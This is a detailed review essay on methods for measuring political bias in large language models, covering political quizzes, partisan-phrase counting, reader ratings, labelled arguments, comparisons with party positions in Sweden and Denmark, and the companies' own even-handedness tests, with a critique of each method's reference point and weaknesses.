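The best defence of political quizzes is that so many of them give similar results. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 quizzes to 24 conversational models, ten times each, for a total of 2,640 tests. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. Both averages are more than two standard deviations from zero, so nearly all the models were on the same side of zero on each axis. Most of the other quizzes also put most models left of centre.

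Rozado used this result to answer the "spinning arrow" criticism, arguing that an arrow that keeps pointing in a similar direction isn't spinning. This is a fair point about direction, and the results from the ten wordings that Röttger and colleagues tried support it.

Rozado also argued that sensitivity to wording is a minor worry, because a model's scores typically varied by only about 8% when it retook a quiz. But this figure isn't comparable to the results of Röttger and colleagues, who used one wording for an entire quiz and then switched to another. Rozado picked a new wording at random for every question, so each total averaged over dozens of wordings and would be fairly stable even if every answer depended on the wording. This is a good way to get a steadier score, but it doesn't show that wording is unimportant.

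The 11 quizzes are also less independent than they look. Four come from one website, IDRlabs, and two are the American and British editions of the same quiz. All 11 have fixed answer options. Rozado added similar instructions to choose one, and used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to an option. If forcing a choice pushes models to the left, it could do so in all 11 quizzes, and their agreement would partly reflect the shared format.

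The Nolan Test is evidence that the quiz format doesn't fully explain the results. It used the same kind of prompts and fixed answers as the other quizzes, but classed most of the models as centrist. The World's Smallest Political Quiz, which also scores economic and personal issues, classed most of them as progressive. The choice of questions or the scoring must therefore matter too. Rozado couldn't explain the discrepancy.

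A centrist result can also mean that a model is answering nearly at random. Rozado tested five base models, which have learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation, and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers. In the later four-method study, Rozado again found base models near the centre on quizzes, although the other three methods showed a very mild left lean.

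### Comparing models in a fixed setting

A quiz might still be useful for comparisons, even if the scores mean little by themselves. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, defend the Political Compass on these grounds. They had seven open models answer it while playing 200,000 invented characters, which took more than 260 million responses. Free-text answers would have been impractical on that scale, and a fixed format let the researchers compare every model and character. They describe the results as changes in behaviour under a standard test, not as a model's fixed beliefs.

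This is a reasonable use of the quiz. When the researchers added right-wing authoritarian cues to the characters, all seven models moved in that direction, and this conclusion doesn't depend on where the centre of the compass is.

Comparisons between models are riskier, because a change of wording doesn't affect every model equally. In the coordinates Röttger and colleagues report, asking how a model "perceives" the statements made Mistral's economic score more left-wing and GPT-3.5's less so. The gap between the two models therefore depends on the wording, and using the same wording for both hides that dependence but doesn't remove it. A fairer comparison would use many wordings and report how often the ranking changes.

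### Has sensitivity to wording fallen?

Debevc and colleagues ran the most thorough of the 2026 tests, on eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, answer order and other details. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but all of these details affected the scores. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. When the models answered in free text first, adding an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved social scores 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end.

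Their results also help distinguish centrist answers from random ones. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre, but about half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as random answering would produce. For the largest Gemma model, the share was about 70%. When the researchers told that model to act as a centrist, the share of strong answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left. The scores can't show whether the model's version of the centre is to the left of the quiz's or the quiz's centre is too far right.

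These models have at most 32 billion parameters and are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Tests on larger models mostly show the same lean. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used the official scoring and presented the answers in both orders, and its baseline model scored firmly left-libertarian.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) dropped the fixed answers and examined which arguments eight models emphasised in open-ended text. All eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, came out left-libertarian, so forced choice alone is unlikely to create the lean. But the lean was often small, with the left-wing share on economic issues ranging from 52% for Grok 4 to 61% for GPT-4o. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play, all eight models except Grok scored left of centre.

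Newer models also seem more willing to take a quiz. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave the four-axis 8values quiz to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Grok and Kimi. In one part of the study, the only missing answers were three refusals by Claude. The models' scores still depended on how the researchers framed the task, though far less on the diplomatic axis. Those framings were deliberate attempts to steer the models, so a large shift may just mean that a model follows instructions well. None of these studies gave the same harmless rewordings to both 2024 models and current ones, so they can't show whether newer models are less sensitive to accidental changes in wording.

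## Does using one party's phrases show that a model leans towards that party?

An auditor who counts phrases can let a model write freely, rather than making it pick an answer as a quiz does, and then check whether its wording is closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. The count is good evidence about the model's vocabulary but much weaker evidence about which side it takes, because a writer can use a party's words without sharing its views.

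### Newspapers as members of Congress

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) developed the method for newspapers. They searched the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress, for two- and three-word phrases that one party used far more than the other. For example, when referring to the federal tax on the assets of people who have died, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

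The economists kept 1,000 phrases and estimated how the use of each varied with the Republican vote share in the speaker's constituency. Then they counted the phrases in the news coverage of 433 daily newspapers. A newspaper's score estimates how Republican its constituency would be if the paper were a member of Congress.

Politicians chose some of this wording deliberately. In 2005 the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to call the accounts in President Bush's Social Security plan "personal" and never "private", and "personal" turned up on the list of Republican phrases and "private" on the Democratic one. A newspaper that adopts a party's term may therefore nudge readers towards that party's view, whether or not its reporters mean to.

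Gentzkow and Shapiro said that their index compares newspapers with one another but not with a benchmark of unbiased reporting. They also estimated that 63% of the variation in newspapers' scores is noise. When they used the index to score members of Congress, the scores correlated at 0.61 with the constituency vote that served as their measure of ideology, so the vote explained about 37% (0.61²) of the variation. They treated the rest as noise and assumed that newspapers' scores are as noisy as politicians'.

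### From speeches to a model's score

Rozado adapted the method to AI models. He took congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022, removed common words and procedural terms, and ranked the two-word phrases by a chi-squared statistic. If the two parties speak about equally much, the ranking comes down to

(R − D)² / (R + D)

where R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase. "Death tax" in 2005 gets 330² / 400 = 272. A phrase that Republicans used four times and Democrats never used gets only 4, although it is more lopsided. The statistic thus favours phrases that are both partisan and common.

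Rozado used a sample of New York Times articles to filter out phrases that rarely appear outside Congress, and kept the top 1,000 for each party. He had each model write 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, a total of 5,160 texts per model.

To compare a model's mix of partisan phrases with each party's, he used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of the distance between two sets of shares:

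JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are phrase i's shares in the two texts, and mᵢ is the average of the two shares. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no phrase in common. The model's score is

JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

so a negative score means that the model is closer to the Democrats. With three phrases and invented shares that roughly follow the 2005 pattern, the calculation looks like this:

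| Phrase | Model | Democrats | Republicans | Adds to distance from Democrats | Adds to distance from Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| death tax | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.143 |
| estate tax | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.143 |
| income tax | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.008 | 0.286 |

For "death tax", for example, the average of the model's and the Republicans' shares is 0.35, and the contribution is

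½ × [0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.35) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.35)] = 0.143

The model's score is 0.008 − 0.286, or about −0.28, which is clearly on the Democratic side. But the model would get the same score if all its texts called for abolishing the estate tax. The calculation also uses only shares, so a model that rarely uses partisan phrases can score the same as one that uses them constantly.

### Results and the four-part index

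All 20 conversational models in Rozado's study used language closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. The six base models showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Rozado also tested two models that he describes as ideologically aligned by training on slanted text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones.

RightwingGPT is the most informative case because its policy recommendations mostly matched its intended right-wing politics. Its positions were further right than its vocabulary suggested. This may be because, as Rozado plausibly suggests, phrases Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", are more common in everyday English than phrases Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget". If so, a neutral writer would score as a Democrat on this scale.

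The gap between base and conversational models doesn't depend on the zero point, so it is better evidence of a leftward shift during later training. This evidence isn't conclusive, because base models often write incoherently, and Rozado acknowledges that this may make their slant look milder than it is.

He combined the phrase score with three other measures. GPT-4o-mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rated how positively the models wrote about public figures on each side. The fourth measure was the result of three political quizzes. To put the four on a common scale, Rozado converted each score x to

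z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation, and then averaged the four z-scores. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least slanted conversational model, followed by Grok Beta, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Zephyr 7B. GPT-4o came 17th of 20, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash came last.

Subtracting the average sets the zero point at the average model, so a typical model gets an index near 0 even if every model leans left. The index can therefore rank models, but evidence that they lean left has to come from the separate scores. The first three of those four scores also use the same generated texts, so an unrepresentative set of prompts would affect three-quarters of the index.

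Four of the five models that rank as least slanted have 7 billion parameters or fewer. Some may rank there because they write less coherently, as base models do. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 1.1 7B came 16th. Rozado says that a different mix of methods might change the ranking.

### The check against AllSides

Rozado checked the phrase count against the AllSides labels of 48 news outlets, using a million articles from 2017 to 2023 and scoring each outlet's articles separately for each year. The correlation was 0.80, compared with the 0.40 that Gentzkow and Shapiro found between their newspaper scores and readers' ratings of the same papers.

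This check uses outlet ratings as ground truth again, even though the phrase count starts from politicians whose party nobody disputes. We should expect some agreement with AllSides even if wording is a poor guide to position, because AllSides measures perceived slant and its reviewers consider wording. When an outlet writes "death tax", the phrase moves its score to the right in the phrase count and may also make it look right-wing to the reviewers. A correlation also can't show whether either scale's zero point is correct.

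Even a perfect correlation for outlets wouldn't show that the method works on AI answers. Outlets choose what to cover, and those choices can be part of their slant. If a conservative site runs more stories about the southern border, for example, the phrase "southern border" helps to identify it as conservative. Rozado chose the topics and people that the models wrote about, so the models' phrases carry much less information about slant in the choice of topics.

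Yan, Das and colleagues, in *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, tested how well partisan language carries over from one kind of text to another. They trained programs on speeches in Congress to tell Democratic from Republican text, then tried them on single articles from other sources. They measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Text to classify | Score, depending on the technique |
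| --- | --- |
| Other speeches in Congress | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Articles from Salon (left-wing) and Townhall (right-wing) | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| Articles from RationalWiki (left-wing) and Conservapedia (right-wing) | 0.47 to 0.49 |

A chatbot's answer is probably more like an encyclopedia article than a speech in Congress, and the programs did no better than guessing on encyclopedia articles. Rozado pooled thousands of texts per model, which would help detect a weak signal if the programs scored 0.6 or 0.7. At 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, there is no signal to detect, however many texts are pooled.

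Yan and colleagues also tried adding congressional speeches to training data from Salon and Townhall. The speeches made the programs perform worse once the training data included at least a tenth of the sites' own articles. Townhall columnists evidently sound different from Republicans in Congress, although both are recognisably partisan.

### Sharing a phrase without sharing a position

A text can match a party's vocabulary because of its subject. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to exclude one newspaper, the Chicago Defender, because its slant score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. "African American", which Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, made up a large share of the newspaper's partisan phrases. The Defender is a historically Black newspaper, so its frequent use of the phrase reflects its subject and readership at least as much as its politics.

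Rozado's study also counts "African Americans" as a Democratic phrase, along with "voting rights". Voting rights was one of his 27 policy topics, and a typical prompt asked the model to discuss how the United States could refine its policies on the topic. A model that merely repeated the question in its answer would have scored as closer to the Democrats. Other topics may have had the opposite effect, but the effects need not balance out.

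Some evidence counts against the topic explanation. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, sorted congressional phrases into 22 topics and found that a speaker's wording within a topic reveals far more about party than the choice of topic does. But their topics are broad, such as "labor" and "tax". A Democrat who talks about the minimum wage and a Republican who talks about union rules could both fall under "labor", so some of the measured difference in wording is still a difference in subject.

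A model may also use one party's phrase because it is the standard term. In 2005 the conservative Washington Times wrote "estate tax" 1.3 times as often as "death tax", so "death tax" made up about 43% of its uses of the two phrases, compared with 89% for Republicans in Congress and 15% for Democrats. On these two phrases, the divergence formula places the newspaper closer to the Democrats (0.07) than to the Republicans (0.18). The newspaper looks Democratic because "estate tax" is the ordinary name of the tax, and an AI model that follows ordinary usage would look Democratic too.

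The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", so this pair of phrases places the two newspapers in the expected order. But a reader can't use the pair to work out what neutral wording would be.

Formal style could have a similar effect. Rozado asked the models for policy recommendations, and his list of Democratic phrases includes "unemployment benefits" and "domestic violence", which are also the terms most policy reports would use. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the models' score formal style explains. A simple comparison would be to score reports by nonpartisan government agencies in the same way.

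Models may also quote a phrase to explain or reject it. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked how newspapers used seven of their phrases and found that 10% of the uses were in quotations, but for "death tax" it was 36%. An answer containing "opponents call it a death tax" counts as Republican language, even if a rebuttal follows.

Finally, phrases can change sides. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate how often each party used a phrase per 100,000 phrases spoken:

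| Phrase and years | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "minimum wage", 1987–88 | 37 | 19 |
| "American people", 2007–08 | 230 | 278 |
| "American people", 2015–16 | 327 | 205 |

"Minimum wage" was a Republican phrase in the late 1980s but is a Democratic one in Rozado's list. "American people" seems to be favored by whichever party doesn't hold the White House, perhaps because parties in opposition like to speak for the people. This pattern holds in every session where the published table lists the expression among the most partisan phrases, and in the 2005 list. An auditor would therefore treat it as a sign of Democratic leanings if they used phrases from 2007–08, but of Republican leanings if they used phrases from 2015–16. Rozado's 13-year window reduces this problem by averaging over three presidents, but it also mixes old and current partisan associations.

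### Differences that arise by chance

Some phrases look partisan only because the sample is small. Suppose speakers use 1,000 phrases exactly twice each, and party has no influence on who says what. On average, Republicans will account for both uses of 250 phrases and Democrats for both uses of another 250, so half the phrases will look perfectly partisan.

Gentzkow and colleagues call this finite-sample bias and show that it can dominate the results. Their data contain 508,352 different phrases, many of them rare. When they assigned speakers to parties at random, the standard estimate still showed large party differences. With the real party labels, it implied that congressional language is no more partisan now than in the past. But in a corrected estimate, the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from one minute of speech rose from 57% in 1989–90 to 73% in 2007–09.

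One of their corrections is to judge each speaker's phrases using only what other speakers said. This keeps one person's chance choice of words from being used both to label a phrase as partisan and to confirm that label.

The bias is probably a minor problem for Rozado's choice of phrases, because the chi-squared statistic favours common ones and he had 13 years of speeches. It matters more when he compares those phrases with a model's writing. Many of the 2,000 phrases may appear only a few times in a model's texts, and random variation in their shares makes the model look further from both parties. Subtracting one distance from the other cancels much, but not necessarily all, of this error. Models that write shorter answers will also have noisier scores.

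Rozado could test for this error by shuffling the speakers' party labels, choosing new phrases and scoring the models again. The models should then score close to zero on average. He reports no such test, so the size of the error is unknown. The error is unlikely to explain why all 20 conversational models leaned the same way, but it could easily affect the order of models with similar scores.

### Separating words from positions

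Phrase counting has advantages. Rozado published his prompts and the models' outputs, so anyone can repeat the count and see which phrases produced a score. The count doesn't need another AI model to judge the text, and the models can write at length without having to choose "agree" or "disagree". Framing is also itself a part of slant. If a model always wrote "death tax", even in otherwise balanced answers, a Democrat could fairly complain.

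That defence works best for pairs of terms with the same meaning, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", but badly for "gun violence" and "southern border", which are different subjects.

Members of Congress both speak and vote, so their language can be compared with how they vote. Gentzkow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between how Republican a member's language was and how conservatively the member voted, but it fell to 0.13 once they accounted for party. Yan and colleagues likewise found that a member's language identified the party very accurately but gave little information about where the member stood within it. Phrases therefore distinguish the parties well but are a poor measure of how far left or right someone is. All of Rozado's conversational models were on the Democratic side, so ranking them by phrases is more like ranking Democrats against one another than telling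 the parties apart.

A researcher could test this directly by varying words and positions separately. They could write one argument for keeping the estate tax and one for abolishing it, then rewrite each in both parties' vocabularies. If the score changed with the vocabulary but not with the position, it would measure only wording. The researcher could also replace the partisan phrases in real AI answers with neutral ones and ask readers, without telling them which version they have, whether the answer still favours a side.

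Some recent studies measure a model's political position by how it votes. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare how models say they would vote with how parties actually voted, so the models' choice of phrases has no effect on the result. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had nine models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. Votes can therefore reflect a tendency to reject change rather than a political leaning.

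Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, used GPT-4o to score how strongly programmes reinforced each party's viewpoints and, separately, how much they criticised or blamed each party. They found that MSNBC and CNN attacked Republican viewpoints more than they reinforced Democratic ones, while Fox News mostly reinforced Republican ones. A phrase count would not separate reinforcement from criticism. However, partisan vocabulary may itself influence GPT-4o's scores. Four other models gave consistent results, but this is reassuring only if the vocabulary doesn't influence their scores in the same way.

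Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a direction in a language model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Pushing the model along that direction changed its style of language and sometimes reversed its position. This gives some support to phrase counting, because it suggests that words and positions are linked inside the model. But partisans usually use their own side's words to argue for its positions, so a direction found by comparing their texts would combine the two even if the model could represent them separately.

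## Do tests that use no outlet ratings reach the same verdict?

Several recent tests assess a model's answers without outlet ratings, quizzes or lists of partisan phrases. Researchers have asked readers whether an answer is slanted and compared a model's texts with the positions of political parties. Journalists have labelled the arguments in answers as left or right, and AI companies have checked whether their models treat requests from both sides alike. In the United States, the tests that give a direction mostly show that models lean left, as the quizzes and citation counts do. Their results differ on how far the models lean and which company's models lean most.

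### Asking readers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked Americans to judge AI models' answers to political questions. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 political topics, comparing answers without knowing which model had written them. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, they judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning.

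Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker left slant in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The models of xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second largest. Harrison also reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average indistinguishable from neutral. That is hard to reconcile with Democrats seeing a slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, unless the two findings are based on different averages.

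The study's most useful result is that respondents from both parties saw a left slant. If only Republicans had seen one, their idea of the centre could have explained it. The sample was also nationally representative, unlike the volunteers who answer AllSides' surveys.

Still, the study measures perception. An answer that accurately reports the evidence on a disputed fact may look partisan to everyone because one party likes the evidence more. Hall concedes that what users find neutral may not be correct, and the study mostly avoids the problem by asking about values. For example, when asked whether to keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning deterrence or victims' families. It's fair to call that answer one-sided whatever one thinks of executions.

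In this study, the middle is an answer that American respondents in 2025 thought favoured neither party. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes grouping people by their position on the issue instead of by party, and defining the middle as an answer that both groups approve of. An answer saying only that the death penalty is a complicated subject would have no slant, but supporters and opponents might both find it useless.

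Perceived slant also changes quickly. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025. Grok, xAI's model, was now perceived as furthest left, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. In the original study, a short instruction to be neutral also reduced the slant that readers perceived.

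### Labelling the arguments

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same questions to newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked the phrases that supported a left- or right-leaning position, then classed each answer as left only, right only or both. When asked about Citizens United, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, OpenAI's model said it should be overturned, while the models from Google and Anthropic each presented opposing views.

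The first three columns below come from Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the Claude and Grok versions. The last two columns are derived from the others.

| Model | Left only | Both | Right only | Left minus right | One-sided answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's model | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 points | 83% |
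| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 points | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 points | 73% |
| Google's Gemini | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 points | 7% |

Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, two answers out of 30, but Grok took one side in 22 answers and Gemini in only two. A user of Grok would mostly get one-sided answers, even though these nearly cancel out across the whole set.

To check consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model label the results. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. OpenAI and Google both said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers.

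The labels depend on someone deciding which answer to each question is right-wing. One question was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Gemini gave arguments for both sides, which counted as balance, and no other model argued for conquest. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most Republicans would also reject conquest, so opposing it doesn't indicate left-wing bias.

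The post's author repeated the test for two models, loosening the conditions step by step:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions, and fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

A question passed the last step only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Judging by the percentages, 19 of the 30 questions passed. Without added instructions, 51 of GPT-5.5's 150 answers were left-only, and 36 of those 51 were to the 11 questions that failed.

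The 30-word limit exaggerates what ordinary users see, though a short answer may still show which argument a model puts first, much as a forced-choice quiz might. The 30% rule is sensible, but it defines the middle by current polls. If more Republicans came to support a policy that few of them support now, a dropped question would come back, and GPT-5.5 could appear to move left even though its answers had not changed.

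A commenter on the post pointed out that a model could always present both sides and still always recommend the left-wing policy. When the author had two newer models rescore the answers for any leftward preference, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed one. Most of these preferences were mild, and only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers counted as solidly left. The scoring models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so each scored answers from its own company's model, though the author also checked samples by hand.

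A critic of GPT-5.5 can therefore quote 80% or 72.6%, and a defender 15.8%. All three describe the same model.

### Parties as the reference

In a country with several parties, an auditor can compare a model with the parties themselves. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) did this for Sweden's September 2026 election in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media caption, and three framings (neutral, positive and negative). Six models received 148,302 prompts in total.

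Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a five-step scale from +2 (supports the proposal only) to −2 (opposes it only). The researchers averaged the labels from the neutral prompts to get a model's position on each proposal. For 97 proposals they also had the positions of all eight parties in parliament, from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. The distance between a model and a party is

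D = (1/97) Σ |bᵢ − pᵢ|

where bᵢ is the model's position on proposal i and pᵢ is the party's.

The Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the country's largest, were closest to all six models, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma, who says that the models don't support any party and that in many cases they are "somewhere towards the middle" of the country's politics.

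The formula weakens that conclusion. The questionnaires have no neutral option, so every party scores −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal. A model that wrote only balanced texts would have bᵢ = 0 throughout, and its distance from a party would be the average of |pᵢ|, which always lies between 1 and 2, as do all 48 distances in the study. Such a model would be "closest" to the party that most often chose the milder answers, "agree" and "disagree", over "completely agree" and "completely disagree", whatever its politics. This matters most for OpenAI's model, which wrote mainly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

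The models also tended to support whatever was proposed. Five of them, on average, favoured both a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which Bruinsma and colleagues treat as pointing in opposite directions. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. The wording of the prompts may be responsible, since the paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already calls for one side. If left-wing and right-wing proposals are about equally common, a model that tends to agree with proposals will score near the middle.

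The finding that Grok differs from the others is stronger, because all six models received the same prompts. Grok opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against an average of −0.03 for the rest). Of the six, it was furthest from the Left Party and nearest to the nationalist Sweden Democrats. Even so, the parties closest to it were the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, practically tied at a distance of 1.49. Grok wrote wholly supportive texts more often than the other models, so some of its apparent toughness on crime and migration could come from a stronger tendency to agree, though that can't explain its opposition to a third legal gender.

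All these positions rest on Gemini's labels. The researchers have prepared 540 texts for human coders to check, but the check isn't finished.

Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar test with American issues, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They explain the difference by saying that Sweden is more left-leaning, for example on taxation and welfare. That is plausible, and it would mean that the same answer can be left-wing in one country and unremarkable in the other. But the two tests didn't use the same models, so the country may not be the only reason.

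A Danish study found that AI models had a political lean and, separately, that they favoured particular parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes how Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave models questionnaires from the 2022 and 2026 elections. They collected the data in February and March 2026. All the models came out at or left of the centre, near parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

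The researchers then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some chatbots never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. A left-right average might not show this at all, because the favoured parties are spread across the spectrum.

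Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, reports something similar from Hungary. When voters' views matched the Tisza party, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended the Democratic Coalition in half of cases, a small party with no significant chance of reaching the 5% threshold for seats. Whether this is bad advice depends on whether a recommendation should consider a party's chances or only its policies. Miyazaki and Hall reduced that ambiguity when they tested five models on a Japanese election. They used the proportional vote, in which people choose a party and have less reason to vote tactically.

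### Companies testing their own models

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 on OpenAI's five kinds of bias. Among older models, o3 had a worst-case score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had one of 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

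These scores have no direction, so 0.107 could mean a lean to either side, or neither. The closest evidence of direction is that charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI set the standard for neutrality itself and illustrated it with example answers it wrote, and even those answers didn't score zero.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code. If one response in 200 were about politics (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. The test also leaves out web search, so its results can't contradict an audit of the sources ChatGPT cites.

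Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts, two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. There are 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and evidence. The scores for even-handedness were:

| Model | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
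| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

This design has the advantage of not needing a left-right scale, but someone still has to decide whether two requests are fair counterparts. For example, one request might ask for evidence that tariffs raise consumer prices, and the other for evidence that they don't. If the evidence is much better on one side, an accurate model will write a stronger answer for that side and lose points.

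The comparison between companies isn't quite fair either. Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which had recently been revised to encourage even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably affect results. Their absence may partly explain GPT-5's lower score, though Gemini ranked first without them.

Both companies have an interest in good results, especially now that federal contracts depend on neutrality. Anthropic's ranking of two competitors above its own models is evidence against crude favouritism, but a company that tests its own models also chooses the definition of bias, the prompts and the grader. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that a model may be unable to detect a slant it shares, and that models' judgments often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Outside testers have interests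 too. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, on what he says are unrelated matters, and the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

Using another company's model as the grader helps a little. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This shows only consistency, since the two models may share errors. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. They had the same instructions but evidently applied different standards of equal treatment. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one reply merely observed that the issue was complex, whereas Claude did not.

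Comparisons with human ratings are less reassuring. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between the average left-right score from three model judges and the average from three people, so the models' average explained about 39% of the variation in the human average. The researchers chose the condition on which the model judges agreed least, so easier texts would probably give a higher correlation.

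*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* calls the companies' benchmarks proprietary and their methods opaque. This criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions, but fairer to OpenAI, whose post gives only a simplified version of its instructions. Anthropic told the Post in June 2026 that it tests for bias before every model launch.

### What recurs and what changes

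| Test | Reference and its middle | Country | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025 | Readers' judgments; an answer that seems to favour neither party | United States | Nearly all of 24 models lean left |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Labelled arguments; an answer that includes both sides | United States | OpenAI's model mostly left only, Gemini mostly both |
| *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, 2026 | The same, limited to questions that divide the parties in polls | United States | GPT-5.5 and Claude mostly give both sides, with a mild left preference in GPT-5.5 |
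| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026 | Party positions; no party clearly nearest | Sweden | No significant party preference, Grok more conservative |
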